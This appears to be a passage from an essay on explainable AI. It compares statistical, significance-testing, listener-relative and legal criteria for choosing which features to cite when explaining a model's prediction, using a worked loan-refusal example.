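The word "statistical" covers two relevance criteria. A philosopher may count a factor as relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome, while a data scientist may keep an attribution if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. These criteria can disagree. In the loan example, the application channel never changes anyone's probability of refusal, but a data scientist who estimated the attributions to the score from enough samples would detect the channel's 2 points.

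### Salmon's statistical-relevance model

Carl Hempel's account, which dominated the philosophy of explanation after 1948, held that an explanation shows why one should have expected the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates his statistical version with a patient who recovers from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. On this account, the treatment explains his recovery if, and only if, most people who take penicillin recover.

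Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied with arguments that have the same form but explain nothing. One credits vitamin C with curing John Jones's cold, since nearly everyone who takes it is well again a week later. But people recover just as often without it. Certainty does not help either. Every man who takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, yet the pills do not explain why Jones isn't pregnant. Salmon concluded that a high probability is the wrong thing to look for, and that the explanatory facts have to make a difference to the probability. Within a reference class $A$, a factor $C$ is relevant to an outcome $B$ if

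$$P(B \mid A \text{ and } C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) explain in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* that Salmon next divides the reference class into subclasses until each one is homogeneous, meaning that no further factor changes the probability of the outcome within it.

In the loan example, let the reference class be applicants for whom a coin flip decides whether each of the ten penalties is present. The lender refuses 27% of them.

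| Feature | Refused, of those who have it | Refused, of those who lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 50% | 4% |
| High card balances | 44% | 10% |
| Either 10-point feature | 38% | 16% |
| Any 5-point feature | 32% | 22% |
| Loan purpose or application channel | 27% | 27% |

Dividing the class by the first eight features gives 256 subclasses. The lender refuses everyone in 69 of them and nobody in the rest, so the last two features make no difference within any subclass. Salmon's model therefore drops these two 2-point features and keeps the same eight that belong to some minimal sufficient set. It still keeps factors with small effects, such as the lack of a savings account. Hempel's rule would have excluded that factor because most people without a savings account get their loans.

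Which features are relevant depends on the reference class. Among applicants with neither missed payments nor high card balances, nobody scores more than 44, so the lender refuses no one and none of the other features is relevant. Among applicants with the four largest penalties, the lender refuses everyone, so again no other feature is relevant. The refused applicant belongs to this second group, so a division that began with those four features could stop there. One that began with other features would stop at a different sufficient set. The model's list for applicants in general has eight factors, and the model provides no basis for choosing a particular four for her.

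### Common causes

A factor can change the probability of an outcome without helping to cause it. A falling barometer makes a storm more likely, but only because low air pressure causes both. Salmon's model partly solves this problem, because once we divide days by air pressure, the barometer reading makes no further difference to the probability of a storm. This requires that someone has measured the pressure and that the barometer sometimes misreads it, since otherwise dividing days by the barometer reading first would make the pressure look irrelevant. Salmon later turned to a theory of causal mechanisms.

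The telephone box on the lender's form has the same problem. The applicants who tick it are exactly those who have moved, so the lender refuses 32% of those who tick it and 22% of the others, the same rates as for the move. No amount of data on past applications would show which of the two the lender penalises. Anyone who can run the model can find out by changing one input at a time. Ticking the box for an applicant who has not moved leaves her score unchanged, while recording a move without ticking the box adds 5 points.

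This is an intervention, because it sets one input and leaves the others unchanged. A model's output depends only on its inputs (and any random numbers it uses), so a hidden common cause cannot produce the change in output. The objection therefore has little force against claims about how a model responds to an input. It still applies to conditional attributions, which assign the telephone box half the effect of the move. It also applies to claims about the world, such as which features make borrowers default, because the lender cannot make people move house to measure the effect.

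### Testing a feature in one prediction

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that some effect is absent, and asks how often results like the observed one would occur if it were true. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, wanted such a test because false positives in an explanation can mislead. An oncologist might conclude from a list of genes that a model had found the drivers of a cancer when the model had ignored them. Their Interpretability Randomization Test works as follows:

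1. Run the model on the actual input and record the output.
2. Replace one feature, or one group of features, with a random draw from values that fit the rest of the input. Run the model again.
3. Repeat this $K$ times and count the runs whose output is at least as large as the original.
4. Add 1 to this count and divide by $K+1$. The result is the p-value.

A small p-value means the original output is unusually large compared with the outputs from the replacements. For photographs, Burns and colleagues drew replacements from a program that paints over part of an image to match its surroundings. For film reviews, they used a language model that fills in missing words.

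In a neural network, changing any input usually changes the output a little, so the null hypothesis that the output does not depend on a feature is nearly always false. A sensitive enough test would keep every feature. Burns and colleagues therefore count a feature as important only if its effect is surprising compared with the replacements.

Surprise is a peculiar measure of relevance for yes-or-no features, because the p-value depends on how common the applicant's value is rather than how many points it adds. Suppose 30% of applicants have missed payments, independently of everything else. Replacing this feature gives the refused applicant a score of 79 in 30% of the draws and 59 in the others, so with many draws the p-value settles at 0.30. A feature that adds only 2 points also gets 0.30 if 30% of applicants share it. If only 1% of applicants used her application channel, which adds 2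 points, its p-value would be about 0.01, and the test would keep the channel and drop missed payments, which add 20. If the output is the refusal instead of the score, every feature gets a p-value of 1, because no single replacement can reverse the decision.

### Testing many features at once

Burns and colleagues also tested 95,518 words in 1,000 film reviews. If none of the words had mattered, a 5% threshold would still have marked about 4,800 of them as relevant. The usual remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features a method reports.

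The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. With $N$ tests and a target rate $\alpha$, it finds the largest rank $r$ at which the p-value is no more than $r\alpha/N$, and keeps the features up to that rank. With ten features and a target of 5%, a feature that is the only one with a low p-value needs 0.005 or less to pass, but four features with p-values of 0.02 would all pass. Whether a feature is kept therefore depends partly on how many others the analyst chose to test.

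Thousands of draws per word would have taken too long, so Burns and colleagues drew only two replacements for each word in the reviews and used a different rule. If a word does not matter, replacing it is as likely to push their measure up as down. The number of large changes in the wrong direction therefore gives an estimate of how many large changes in the right direction are due to chance. With a target of 15%, the method selected about 4% of the words, including "terrible" and "disappointed".

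The replacements can be unrealistic. For a photograph of an airship, the model's confidence in the right answer fell from 0.970 to 0.052 when the program painted over the airship, and to 0.811 when it painted over a patch of sky instead. The method selected both patches. Burns and colleagues attribute the second drop to an unrealistic replacement, which a user could at least see by looking at the altered image.

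Tests can also miss features that matter. In one simulation with correlated features, the output depended on whether both features in certain pairs were extreme. The randomization test made no false discoveries but also found none of the important features. A test's failure to select a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it.

### Tests and Shapley values

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) ask in *SHAP-XRT* whether a large Shapley value is necessarily statistically significant. They imagine a clinician who sees values of 0.35 for a patient's weight, 0.30 for age, 0.20 for height and 0.15 for blood pressure, and has no principled way to decide which to report.

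Their test fixes a group of the patient's features and draws the others from patients who have the same values for that group. It then fixes the feature in question as well. The null hypothesis is that this doesn't change the distribution of outputs. A feature has one such test for every group it could join, just as the Shapley formula has one term for every group. Rejecting the combined null hypothesis means that the feature affects the output when added to at least one group. For the refusal, with independent features, the combined hypothesis is true only of loan purpose and application channel, so a perfect test would keep the same eight features as before.

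When the output lies between 0 and 1 and the test uses many draws, Teneggi and colleagues prove that

$$\text{expected p-value of the combined test} \ \le\ 2\,(1-\phi_i)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature's Shapley value. The bound gives the clinician no help. For weight it is 1.3, and every p-value is at most 1 anyway. To guarantee an expected p-value of 0.05, a feature needs a Shapley value of 0.975, which means that it accounts for nearly the whole prediction. The individual terms are little better. At the 5% level, a contribution anywhere between −0.22 and 0.95 does not settle what the test would say. Anyone who wants to know whether a moderate Shapley value is significant has to run the tests.

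### The model and the data

Both of these methods make claims about a single prediction. Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, instead test whether a feature helps a model across many cases. They scramble or erase the feature in held-out data and check whether the model's errors typically grow. They also arrange features in a hierarchy and test each group before its members. In medical records, for example, they test all diseases of the esophagus as a group before they test esophagitis. For a model that predicted asthma attacks, there were 8,740 possible tests. Testing groups helps with the problem of choosing units, because a group can pass when the evidence is too weak to single out any member. If the lender recorded missed payments by quarter, the four quarters might pass together but not separately. A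 feature that passes matters to the model's accuracy in general, but it may have made no difference to a particular applicant.

Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, make claims about the data. They define a feature as important if it carries information about the real outcome that the other features lack. Their method trains a model, replaces the feature with a constant such as zero, and measures how much worse the predictions become. It splits the data afresh for each feature to keep the errors for different features from being correlated. It then sets the cutoff by counting large negative results, much like the rule for the film reviews. An earlier approach retrains the model without each feature in turn, which is far slower. Using a constant also avoids having to model how the features are distributed, but the method's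 guarantee holds only for large samples and only if the model learns the data well enough.

The lender could use this method to test which items on its form help to predict default. The results might differ completely from the points table, since an item can carry 20 points and have no connection with default. The definition can also miss relevant items that duplicate each other. If people who move always tick the telephone box, neither item adds information once the other is known, and both count as unimportant even if movers default more often.

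| Test | Null hypothesis | Replacement values | What the claim concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | The output is no larger than replacements would give | Draws that fit the rest of the input | One prediction |
| Teneggi and colleagues | Adding the feature to a group leaves the outputs' distribution unchanged | Draws that fit the features already fixed | One prediction |
| Lee and colleagues | Disturbing the feature does not change the model's typical error | Scrambled or erased values | The model |
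| Wen and colleagues | Replacing the feature does not worsen the best predictions | A constant | The data |

### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for running thousands of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. Several popular methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

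The paper's first demonstration uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with all its weights randomized. Some of its internal activations still correlated significantly, at the usual 5% level, with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests should remove this result, as it did for the salmon.

In the next experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a review's sentiment from each layer of the properly trained BERT. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer, but they did not do significantly better on any layer of the trained model than on 100 randomly reinitialized copies. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "terrible". Some results do pass this comparison. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat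 the random copies. Probes predicting the locations of places did clearly better on the final layers of Pythia-160m, a small model, than on versions with randomized layers.

Its lesson for feature attributions is more limited, because SHAP can correctly describe the function that a random network computes. If someone shuffled the points in the lender's table, the attributions would still add up to the applicant's score, and they would be correct for the shuffled table. But a tidy list of attributions is not evidence that the model learned something sensible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests measuring how well attributions match the effects of actual interventions, and comparing the result with that for randomized networks.

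The paper regards chance findings as an easier problem than incompatible explanations that fit equally well. In its example, a network copies its input to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B alone, so preferring the smallest explanation leaves them tied. Setting each component separately resolves the tie by showing that the output depends on both. Similarly, each of the refused applicant's 25 minimal sufficient sets guarantees the refusal, so a test for chance findings would not reject any of them.

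### More samples

Suppose a lender uses a complicated model and estimates one applicant's attributions by sampling. Loan purpose gets 2 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 1.5. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives $z = 1.33$, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the lender leaves loan purpose out of the explanation. An analyst repeats the calculation with four times as many samples. The estimate is still 2 points, but the standard error has halved to 0.75, so $z = 2.67$ and the result is significant. Loan purpose now goes into the explanation because the analyst used more samples, although it is no more important than before.

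Teneggi and colleagues show that if their test compares average outputs, and the number of samples behind each average grows without limit, any positive contribution, however tiny, gets the smallest p-value the test can produce. In the randomization test of Burns and colleagues, by contrast, more draws only bring the p-value closer to the rarity of the feature's effect. Extra computing therefore doesn't change which features the test keeps in the long run, but the test still doesn't measure the size of the effect.

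Testing for a nonzero attribution is useful when sampling error is a real risk. It can stop a lender from telling an applicant about a factor that appeared only because the software drew an unlucky sample, and false-discovery control limits how often this happens across hundreds of features. The original points table has no sampling error, so there is nothing to test, but the list still has ten entries. A test cannot remove a small effect that is real, and a feature that fails the test might pass with more samples. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also implies that a significant attribution does not show how the output would respond to a small change in the feature.

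The lender could instead test the null hypothesis that a factor's attribution is no more than some minimum. With a minimum of 4 points, the test would almost certainly exclude loan purpose however many samples the analyst drew, but would eventually include the eight larger penalties. With a minimum of 8 points, it would include only the four largest. The minimum is then a size cutoff, and the lender can't use the samples to choose between 4 points and 8.

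## Relevance to the person who asks

A cutoff can also depend on the person who wants the explanation. When people explain events to each other, they leave out most of the causes, and what they leave out depends partly on whom they are talking to. Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* mentions a story about a fatal car crash that contains over 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs. All of them are relevant to the crash, but people explaining it cite only a few. In the philosophy and psychology research Miller reviews, people choose causes mainly by considering what differs from the foil, what is unusual, what the listener doesn't know yet and what somebody could have changed.

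### Refused, compared with whom?

The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a test for contrastive explanations called the Difference Condition. It requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q didn't happen. Miller's review gives the example of a program that classifies one picture as a fly and another as a beetle. The number of eyes can explain the difference, since the fly has five and the beetle has two, but the number of legs can't, since both have six.

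Suppose the refused applicant has a friend whose application the lender approved. The friend has missed payments, high card balances, short employment and both 2-point features, which add up to 49 points. The question "Why was I refused and she approved?" then has a definite answer. The applicant also has a short credit history and all four 5-point features, which add exactly the 30 points that separate the applicant's 79 from the friend's 49. This answer omits missed payments and high card balances, the two largest attributions, because the friend has them too. It includes the lack of a savings account, which most of the size rules would have excluded.

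These five features aren't but-for factors, because the applicant would have to lose all five to reach 49. Any one of them would have been enough to get the friend refused, since she was a point below the threshold. With the friend as the baseline, the features' Shapley values are 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5 points for the score, and 1/5 each for the refusal, because whichever feature is added first turns an approval into a refusal.

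The list changes if the applicant compares herself with someone else. An approved applicant with the same penalties except those for missed payments and high card balances would score 44, and the list would then contain only those two features. A lender that picks the comparison can therefore keep a factor out of the explanation by choosing an approved applicant who shares it. Letting the applicant pick would prevent this, but she will rarely know anything about other people's applications.

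Some evidence suggests that people drop shared features without being told to. In an experiment that Miller describes, Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked one group of participants to describe some robots and another to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. The first group mentioned significantly more features, while the second concentrated on those that set the category apart from the alternatives.

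### Unusual and controllable causes

Two people who ask about the same event with the same foil may still have several differences to choose from. Psychologists have studied this choice by asking people to "undo" an event in their imagination. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car. The driver was a teenager under the influence of drugs. In one version, Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view. In the other, he had taken his normal route but left a bit early. Participants imagined being a member of his family and completed a sentence that began "if only". They undid the route more often when it was unusual, and the departure time more often when he had left early.

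People prefer abnormal causes, but abnormality isn't simply low probability. Kahneman and Tversky noted that participants did not simply choose the least likely event in the story to undo. Their choice also depended on perspective, and those who imagined being related to the truck driver more often imagined undoing something he had done.

Vittorio Girotto and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to mentally undo an event that somebody controlled. In their story, Mr Bianchi comes home late and finds his wife unconscious on the floor, and she later dies. Four things delayed him: his decision to stop at a bar for a drink, and three events he didn't choose, such as abnormal traffic. The experimenters varied the order of these events, but participants overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar wherever it came, and whether or not it was normal for him. In a second experiment, they were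 less inclined to undo a stop that an asthma attack had forced on him.

For the loan, these two preferences can select different features. If 60% of applicants have high card balances and 3% have recently opened an account, the new account is the more abnormal factor, though it carries a third of the points. Controllability is also ambiguous. The applicant could have paid on time, so somebody assigning blame would mention her missed payments. But she can't undo them now, so somebody advising her on her next application would talk about her card balances and savings. The experiments show which causes people single out in stories, but not that an explanation built from those causes would help a loan applicant. The change in perspective alone was also enough to change people's answers.

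### What the listener already knows

Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher, held that people ask for explanations of facts that surprise them, and that an explanation is information that would have made the fact less surprising. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, adapt one of his examples. A woman comes back tanned from a work trip, and when a friend asks why, she says she was in Rome. Her answer explains the tan because he can infer it was sunny and she spent time outside. It explains the tan less well if he knows it rained in Rome all week, or if he already knew where she had been.

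Halpern and Pearl put this idea into a definition, which Harding and colleagues summarise. A set of facts explains an outcome to a listener if:

1. the listener knows that the outcome occurred;
2. the facts are an actual cause of the outcome in every situation the listener considers possible in which they hold;
3. no smaller set of these facts meets condition 2; and
4. the listener considers it possible that the facts do not hold.

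A loan officer might know the points table and that the lender refused the applicant, but not have seen the application. Each of the eight features worth at least 5 points then passes all four conditions by itself, because it is an actual cause of the refusal whenever the lender refuses someone who has it. The third condition forbids adding a second feature, so the definition leaves eight explanations to choose from, of one feature each.

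Halpern and Pearl compare explanations by their explanatory power, which is the probability that the cited factor would cause the outcome, given what the listener believed before learning the outcome. If a coin flip decides each penalty, a feature's explanatory power is the refusal rate among applicants who have it, which is highest for missed payments. The explanation given to the officer would therefore cite missed payments, which on their own make refusal as likely as not.

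The applicant knows what is in her application but not how the lender scores it, which is the reverse of the officer's position. Since she doesn't doubt that she missed payments, the fourth condition rules them out as an explanation for her, along with her other nine penalties. Yet she learns from a letter citing her missed payments that the lender penalises them. Harding and colleagues reject the last three conditions partly for reasons like this, and in their own account they treat "because" as information about what causes what.

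### Most Relevant Explanation

Software can also select the factors a listener would find informative. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, work with diagrams of variables that give probabilities for how each variable depends on others. Doctors and engineers use these networks to infer hidden faults from symptoms. Older methods gave explanations that were either too short, naming a single fault, or too long, giving the state of every component. Some methods trimmed the long explanations with hand-set thresholds, which Yuan and colleagues consider rather arbitrary.

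Their alternative is to find the set of facts $x$ with the highest generalized Bayes factor for the evidence $e$:

$$GBF(x; e) = \frac{P(e \mid x)}{P(e \mid \bar{x})}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ means that at least one of the facts in $x$ is false. The score is high when the evidence is likely if $x$ holds and unlikely otherwise. Adding an irrelevant fact to an explanation lowers its score. The top of the fraction stays the same, but the bottom rises because $\bar{x}$ now includes cases where only the irrelevant fact is false.

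In one test, current flows through a circuit whose four gates, A to D, conduct only when defective. Current can reach the output if A is defective, or if B is defective together with C or D. The most probable defect is in B, but current can't reach the output through B alone. If explanations were ranked only by how probable they make the evidence, the best one would be that all four gates are defective. The generalized Bayes factor is highest for defects in B and C together, at 42.62. Adding that A works lowers it slightly, to 42.15. A defect in A is a good explanation by itself, with a score of 39.44, but once B and C are known to be defective, learning that A is too makes the current only 1.03 times as likely.

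Yuan and colleagues prove that a fact $y$ does not improve an existing explanation $x$ if

$$\frac{P(e \mid y, x)}{P(e \mid \bar{y}, x)} \ \le\ \frac{P(e)}{P(e \mid \bar{x})}$$

So the method can leave out a fact that raises the probability of the evidence. In the loan example, $x$ is missed payments and $y$ is high card balances, with coin flips as before. Among applicants with missed payments, high card balances make refusal 3.9 times as likely. This is below the right-hand side, 6.9, so the method leaves them out. Missed payments alone score 12.8, the two features together 8.5 and the four largest penalties 4.5. No other combination scores higher than missed payments alone.

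Unlike the size rules, the method picks the length of the explanation without a hand-set cutoff. But in the loan example it stops at one feature, missed payments, which leads to refusal only half the time. It chooses that feature because the lender rarely refuses applicants without missed payments. This makes sense when an engineer has to infer which hidden fault is present. Here the lender already knows all ten penalties, and the method identifies what one would guess from a refusal, which is not what the applicant asked about.

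### The explanation game

The listener's purpose can matter as much as her knowledge. David Watson and Luciano Floridi make this part of a formal framework in *The Explanation Game*, a 2020 paper that shares its title with the earlier work on reference populations. In their game, Alice wants to understand a model's prediction. Bob can run the model as often as he likes and offers her simpler models of how it behaves near her case. Over several rounds of questions and answers, they look for the best trade-offs between accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Simplicity is how easily Alice in particular understands the explanation. Relevance depends on the decision she faces, so Bob needs to know her options, how much she values each outcome and what she believes.

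Watson and Floridi give the example of a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. It refuses a poor black woman and tells her that the reason was her finances. Her race would have been an equally accurate and simple reason, and it matters far more if she is deciding whether to sue. Watson and Floridi call this counterfactual eclipse. The example shows that accuracy and simplicity are not enough to choose between two reasons. However, the eclipse happens only because the bank gives one reason, and a minimal sufficient set would have to include both, since neither being poor nor being black guarantees a refusal at this bank.

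Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, lets the person asking set upper limits on how much error, complexity and irrelevance she will accept. He also builds her preferences into the attributions, which he calls rational Shapley values. In a medical example, Bert and Ernie have identical data and the same predicted risk of diabetes. Both want to lower their risk, but Bert doesn't want to eat fewer carbohydrates and Ernie doesn't want to eat less fat. Their ordinary Shapley values would be the same, but their rational ones differ because the method compares each man with cases selected to fit his preferences. Neither man's attributions are wrong, but someone who wanted to know how the model treats these patients would need to see what the two sets have in common.

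### Speaker and listener

Harding and colleagues go furthest in treating explanation as communication. Many philosophers have said that good explanations depend on the audience, but few have given a rule for comparing two explanations of the same event. This account takes one from linguistics, where researchers model conversation as reasoning about what the other person will understand:

1. A literal listener hears "because $X$" and discards every situation in which $X$ was not a cause. He then chooses an action by its expected payoff in the situations that remain.
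2. A speaker who knows the true situation predicts this and chooses the message that will lead him to the best result, minus the cost of producing and understanding the message.
3. A more sophisticated listener considers why the speaker chose this message over the others.

The goodness of an explanation $m$ is how much better off it leaves this last listener:

$$\text{Goodness}(m) = \sum_a \pi_L(a \mid m)\,R(a) \;-\; \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,R(a)$$

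$R(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in the true situation, $\pi_L(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the listener takes that action after hearing $m$, and $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability that the listener would have taken it without an explanation. If a listener has no particular decision to make, the payoffs can represent general goals, such as knowing how to control the outcome.

The third step explains why it can help to mention something the listener already knows. In one example, Bob is late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause but wonders whether a forgotten birthday is another. If a friend says "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday was not a cause, since the friend would have mentioned it. The same inference is dangerous in a refusal letter, because an applicant who reads four reasons may conclude that there were no others.

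#### Two answers that rule out equally much

Two messages can be equally informative and still differ in value. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who also has a thatched roof, asks why. He thinks it equally likely that a fire needs only thatch, only drought, both, or either one. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to him in every case, while keeping it is worth 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise. In fact, a fire needs both. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one of Bob's four possibilities, but only the thatch is relevant to his decision.

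How much this helps depends on how Bob chooses. With the model's rationality setting at 1, a literal listener replaces the roof 62% of the time with no explanation, 73% after hearing about the thatch and 58% after hearing about the drought. A true explanation can therefore leave him slightly worse off than no explanation. But a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof in all three cases, so the choice of explanation matters in this example only if Bob sometimes makes mistakes.

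#### When the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants

Usually the speaker doesn't know which decision the listener faces. Harding and colleagues then assume that he wants to be able to control outcomes of this kind, and represent this by a manipulation game. The listener picks one factor to change, and his score is the probability that changing it would alter the outcome across the situations that might arise. Suppose that 10% of houses have thatched roofs and that there is a drought 80% of the time:

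| Cause of fires | Score for changing the roof | Score for changing the drought |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Either is enough | 0.2 | 0.9 |

When both are needed, the roof usually determines the outcome, because there is usually a drought. When either is enough, the roof matters only in the rare times without a drought. The speaker should therefore cite the abnormal cause in the first case and the normal one in the second, and a growing number of experiments have found that people do this. A rule that always selected the unusual feature would get some cases wrong, particularly overdetermined ones like the applicant's refusal.

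For the loan, with coin flips again, changing missed payments would alter the decision for 46% of possible applicants. The figure is 34% for high card balances, 21% for each 10-point feature, 10% for each 5-point feature and zero for the last two. This ranking matches the order of size. But the game scores factors across possible applicants, not for the actual one. "Missed payments" is the best single answer about how the lender decides in general, but it is useless as advice to this applicant, for whom no single change would make any difference.

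#### What another reason costs

In this account, a penalty for each reason limits how long an explanation should be. A speaker adds a reason only if it helps the listener by more than the penalty. Suppose the applicant wants to reapply, can change anything except her missed payments, and will act on everything the letter lists. Getting the loan is worth 1 to her, and each item in the letter carries a penalty of 0.1.

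| Letter | Result if she acts on it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, high card balances | 64 points, refused | −0.2 |
| High card balances, short employment, no savings account | 49 points, approved | 0.7 |
| The four largest penalties | 44 points, approved | 0.6 |
| All ten penalties | 20 points, approved | 0 |

Three items is the best length here as long as each item costs less than a third of the loan's value to her, because no shorter letter can get her approved. Her goal largely replaces the arbitrary cutoff used in the size rules. But nine different lists of three items would succeed, so the lender also has to know which changes are easiest for her. If she wanted to check the decision for mistakes instead, the best letter might list all ten items.

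### Tests with users

Experiments are needed to determine whether people reason better with selected explanations. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a system that collects people's judgments on a small dataset and uses them to decide which parts of a model's reasoning to show. The participants gave these judgments themselves in one study, and a panel of similar users gave them in another.

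The selective explanations showed promise in reducing over-reliance (following a system's advice when it is wrong), improving the decisions that people and the system made together, and improving how people perceived the system. One plausible reason for the effect on over-reliance is that a prediction looks weak when little of the model's reasoning remains after filtering. But Lai and colleagues attribute some of the benefits to letting people give their own input. Someone who has just thought about which evidence matters may judge a prediction more carefully, regardless of the explanation shown with it. The results are therefore stronger evidence for involving users than for shortening the list of factors.

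Which explanations people prefer is a separate question from which ones help them, and the evidence on whether they prefer shorter ones is mixed. In a study that Miller reports, Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman called Cheryl who was gaining weight, tired and nauseous. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one that combined a lack of exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. They preferred a single cause that accounted for everything, which a shortened list of penalties does not provide. Harding and colleagues cite later studies in which people often preferred explanations with more causal mechanisms to those with fewer.

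### Filtering out the surprise

A filter that keeps only the factors people expect may remove one they need to know about. LIME showed that a classifier of posts about atheism and Christianity gave weight to the word "Posting", an accident of its data. People asked to mark the words relevant to religion would not have chosen "Posting", so a filter built from their judgments would have hidden it and left a reassuring list of religious words.

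Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, accept that a feature's relevance depends on the listener's interests as well as on its statistical weight. But they warn that whoever selects the explanation can use it to discourage people from contesting a decision, for example by citing an acceptable feature that is a proxy for a legally protected one. The communication-first account assumes a perfectly cooperative speaker. Harding and colleagues say that future work could drop this assumption, and it would have to do so to cover a lender that may face a lawsuit and might therefore want to discourage challenges.

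One reply is that matching people's expectations is only one way to select features for a listener. A rule based on novelty would rank "Posting" first, because the user would least expect it. A method by Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown takes a similar approach. It sorts features by their role as evidence, so it can distinguish a feature that usually matters from one that matters unexpectedly in this case. They call the result a "justification". According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, Biran and McKeown use this word for an answer to why we should believe a prediction, and "explanation" for an answer to how the system arrived at it. Expected features may be enough to justify a correct prediction, but they can't replace an account of how the model reached it.

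This reply works well for an engineer, who can review every surprise and decide which are bugs. It is harder to apply to a lender's customers, because the lender would have to know what each customer expects. A feature that surprises an applicant may also have contributed too little to affect her refusal. A system could combine the two tests by first finding the features that affected the decision and then choosing the surprising ones.

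Mittelstadt and colleagues propose dialogue as a remedy. If the applicant can ask further questions, name her own foil and dispute the answers, the lender's first selection matters less. She could ask whether she would have got the loan without the missed payments, and learn that she would not. But she can only ask about factors that occur to her, and nobody would think to ask whether a classifier had relied on the word "Posting". So either the conversation has to start from a list selected without regard to what she expects, or the full list has to remain available alongside the short one.

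## Principal reasons in law

US law restricts which relevance criterion a lender can use to explain why it refused someone credit. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to prevent discrimination in lending. Its implementing rules, Regulation B, require lenders to tell refused applicants why. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, publishes them with an official commentary that covers how many reasons to give and how to find them.

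### Specific and principal reasons

A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. The lender can't just write that she failed to reach its qualifying score. This rules out the most abstract explanation of the loan refusal, "the applicant had at least 50 points", which is true of everyone the lender turns down.

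The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* limits the reasons to factors that the lender's system scored. The lender therefore could not cite the box for a new telephone number, even though a conditional attribution gives it a share. The lender also cannot leave out a principal reason because it looks strange. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. A filter that kept only the features people expect would break this rule.

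The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so an applicant may have to guess which way the factor worked. The lender also does not have to tell her what would have changed the decision.

Some lenders score an application first and then have a loan officer review it. The reasons given must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage and the officer turns her down, the reasons must be factors the officer reviewed, even if the score also used them. As with McDonnell's loan candidate, the letter can omit a second ground that would have led to a refusal anyway, here because the lender never reached that stage.

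Regulation B does not set a number of reasons. The CFPB comments only that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". Ribeiro and colleagues gave the same kind of justification for capping the number of features in LIME. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, however, a lender that used a credit score in its refusal must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or up to five if one of them is the number of inquiries (requests to see the person's credit report). Disclosing these factors does not satisfy ECOA, which requires the reasons for the refusal and not just for the credit score.

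The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if there are five, so the remark about four reasons does not set a maximum. Neither the regulation nor the commentary defines "principal", but for scoring systems the commentary describes two acceptable methods of selecting reasons.

### Two accepted comparisons

Both methods compare the applicant's score on each factor with a group's average score on that factor. The first uses applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. The second uses all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. In the loan example points are penalties, so the reasons are the factors on which her penalty is furthest above the average:

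$$g_i = p_i - \bar{p}_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the applicant's penalty for factor $i$, $\bar{p}_i$ is the group's average penalty and $g_i$ is the gap between them. With invented averages, the results are:

| Feature | Her points | Average, just approved | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| High card balances | 15 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
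| Short employment | 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Short credit history | 10 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Each of the four 5-point features | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Each of the two 2-point features | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for all ten | 79 | 46 | 33 | 30 | 49 |

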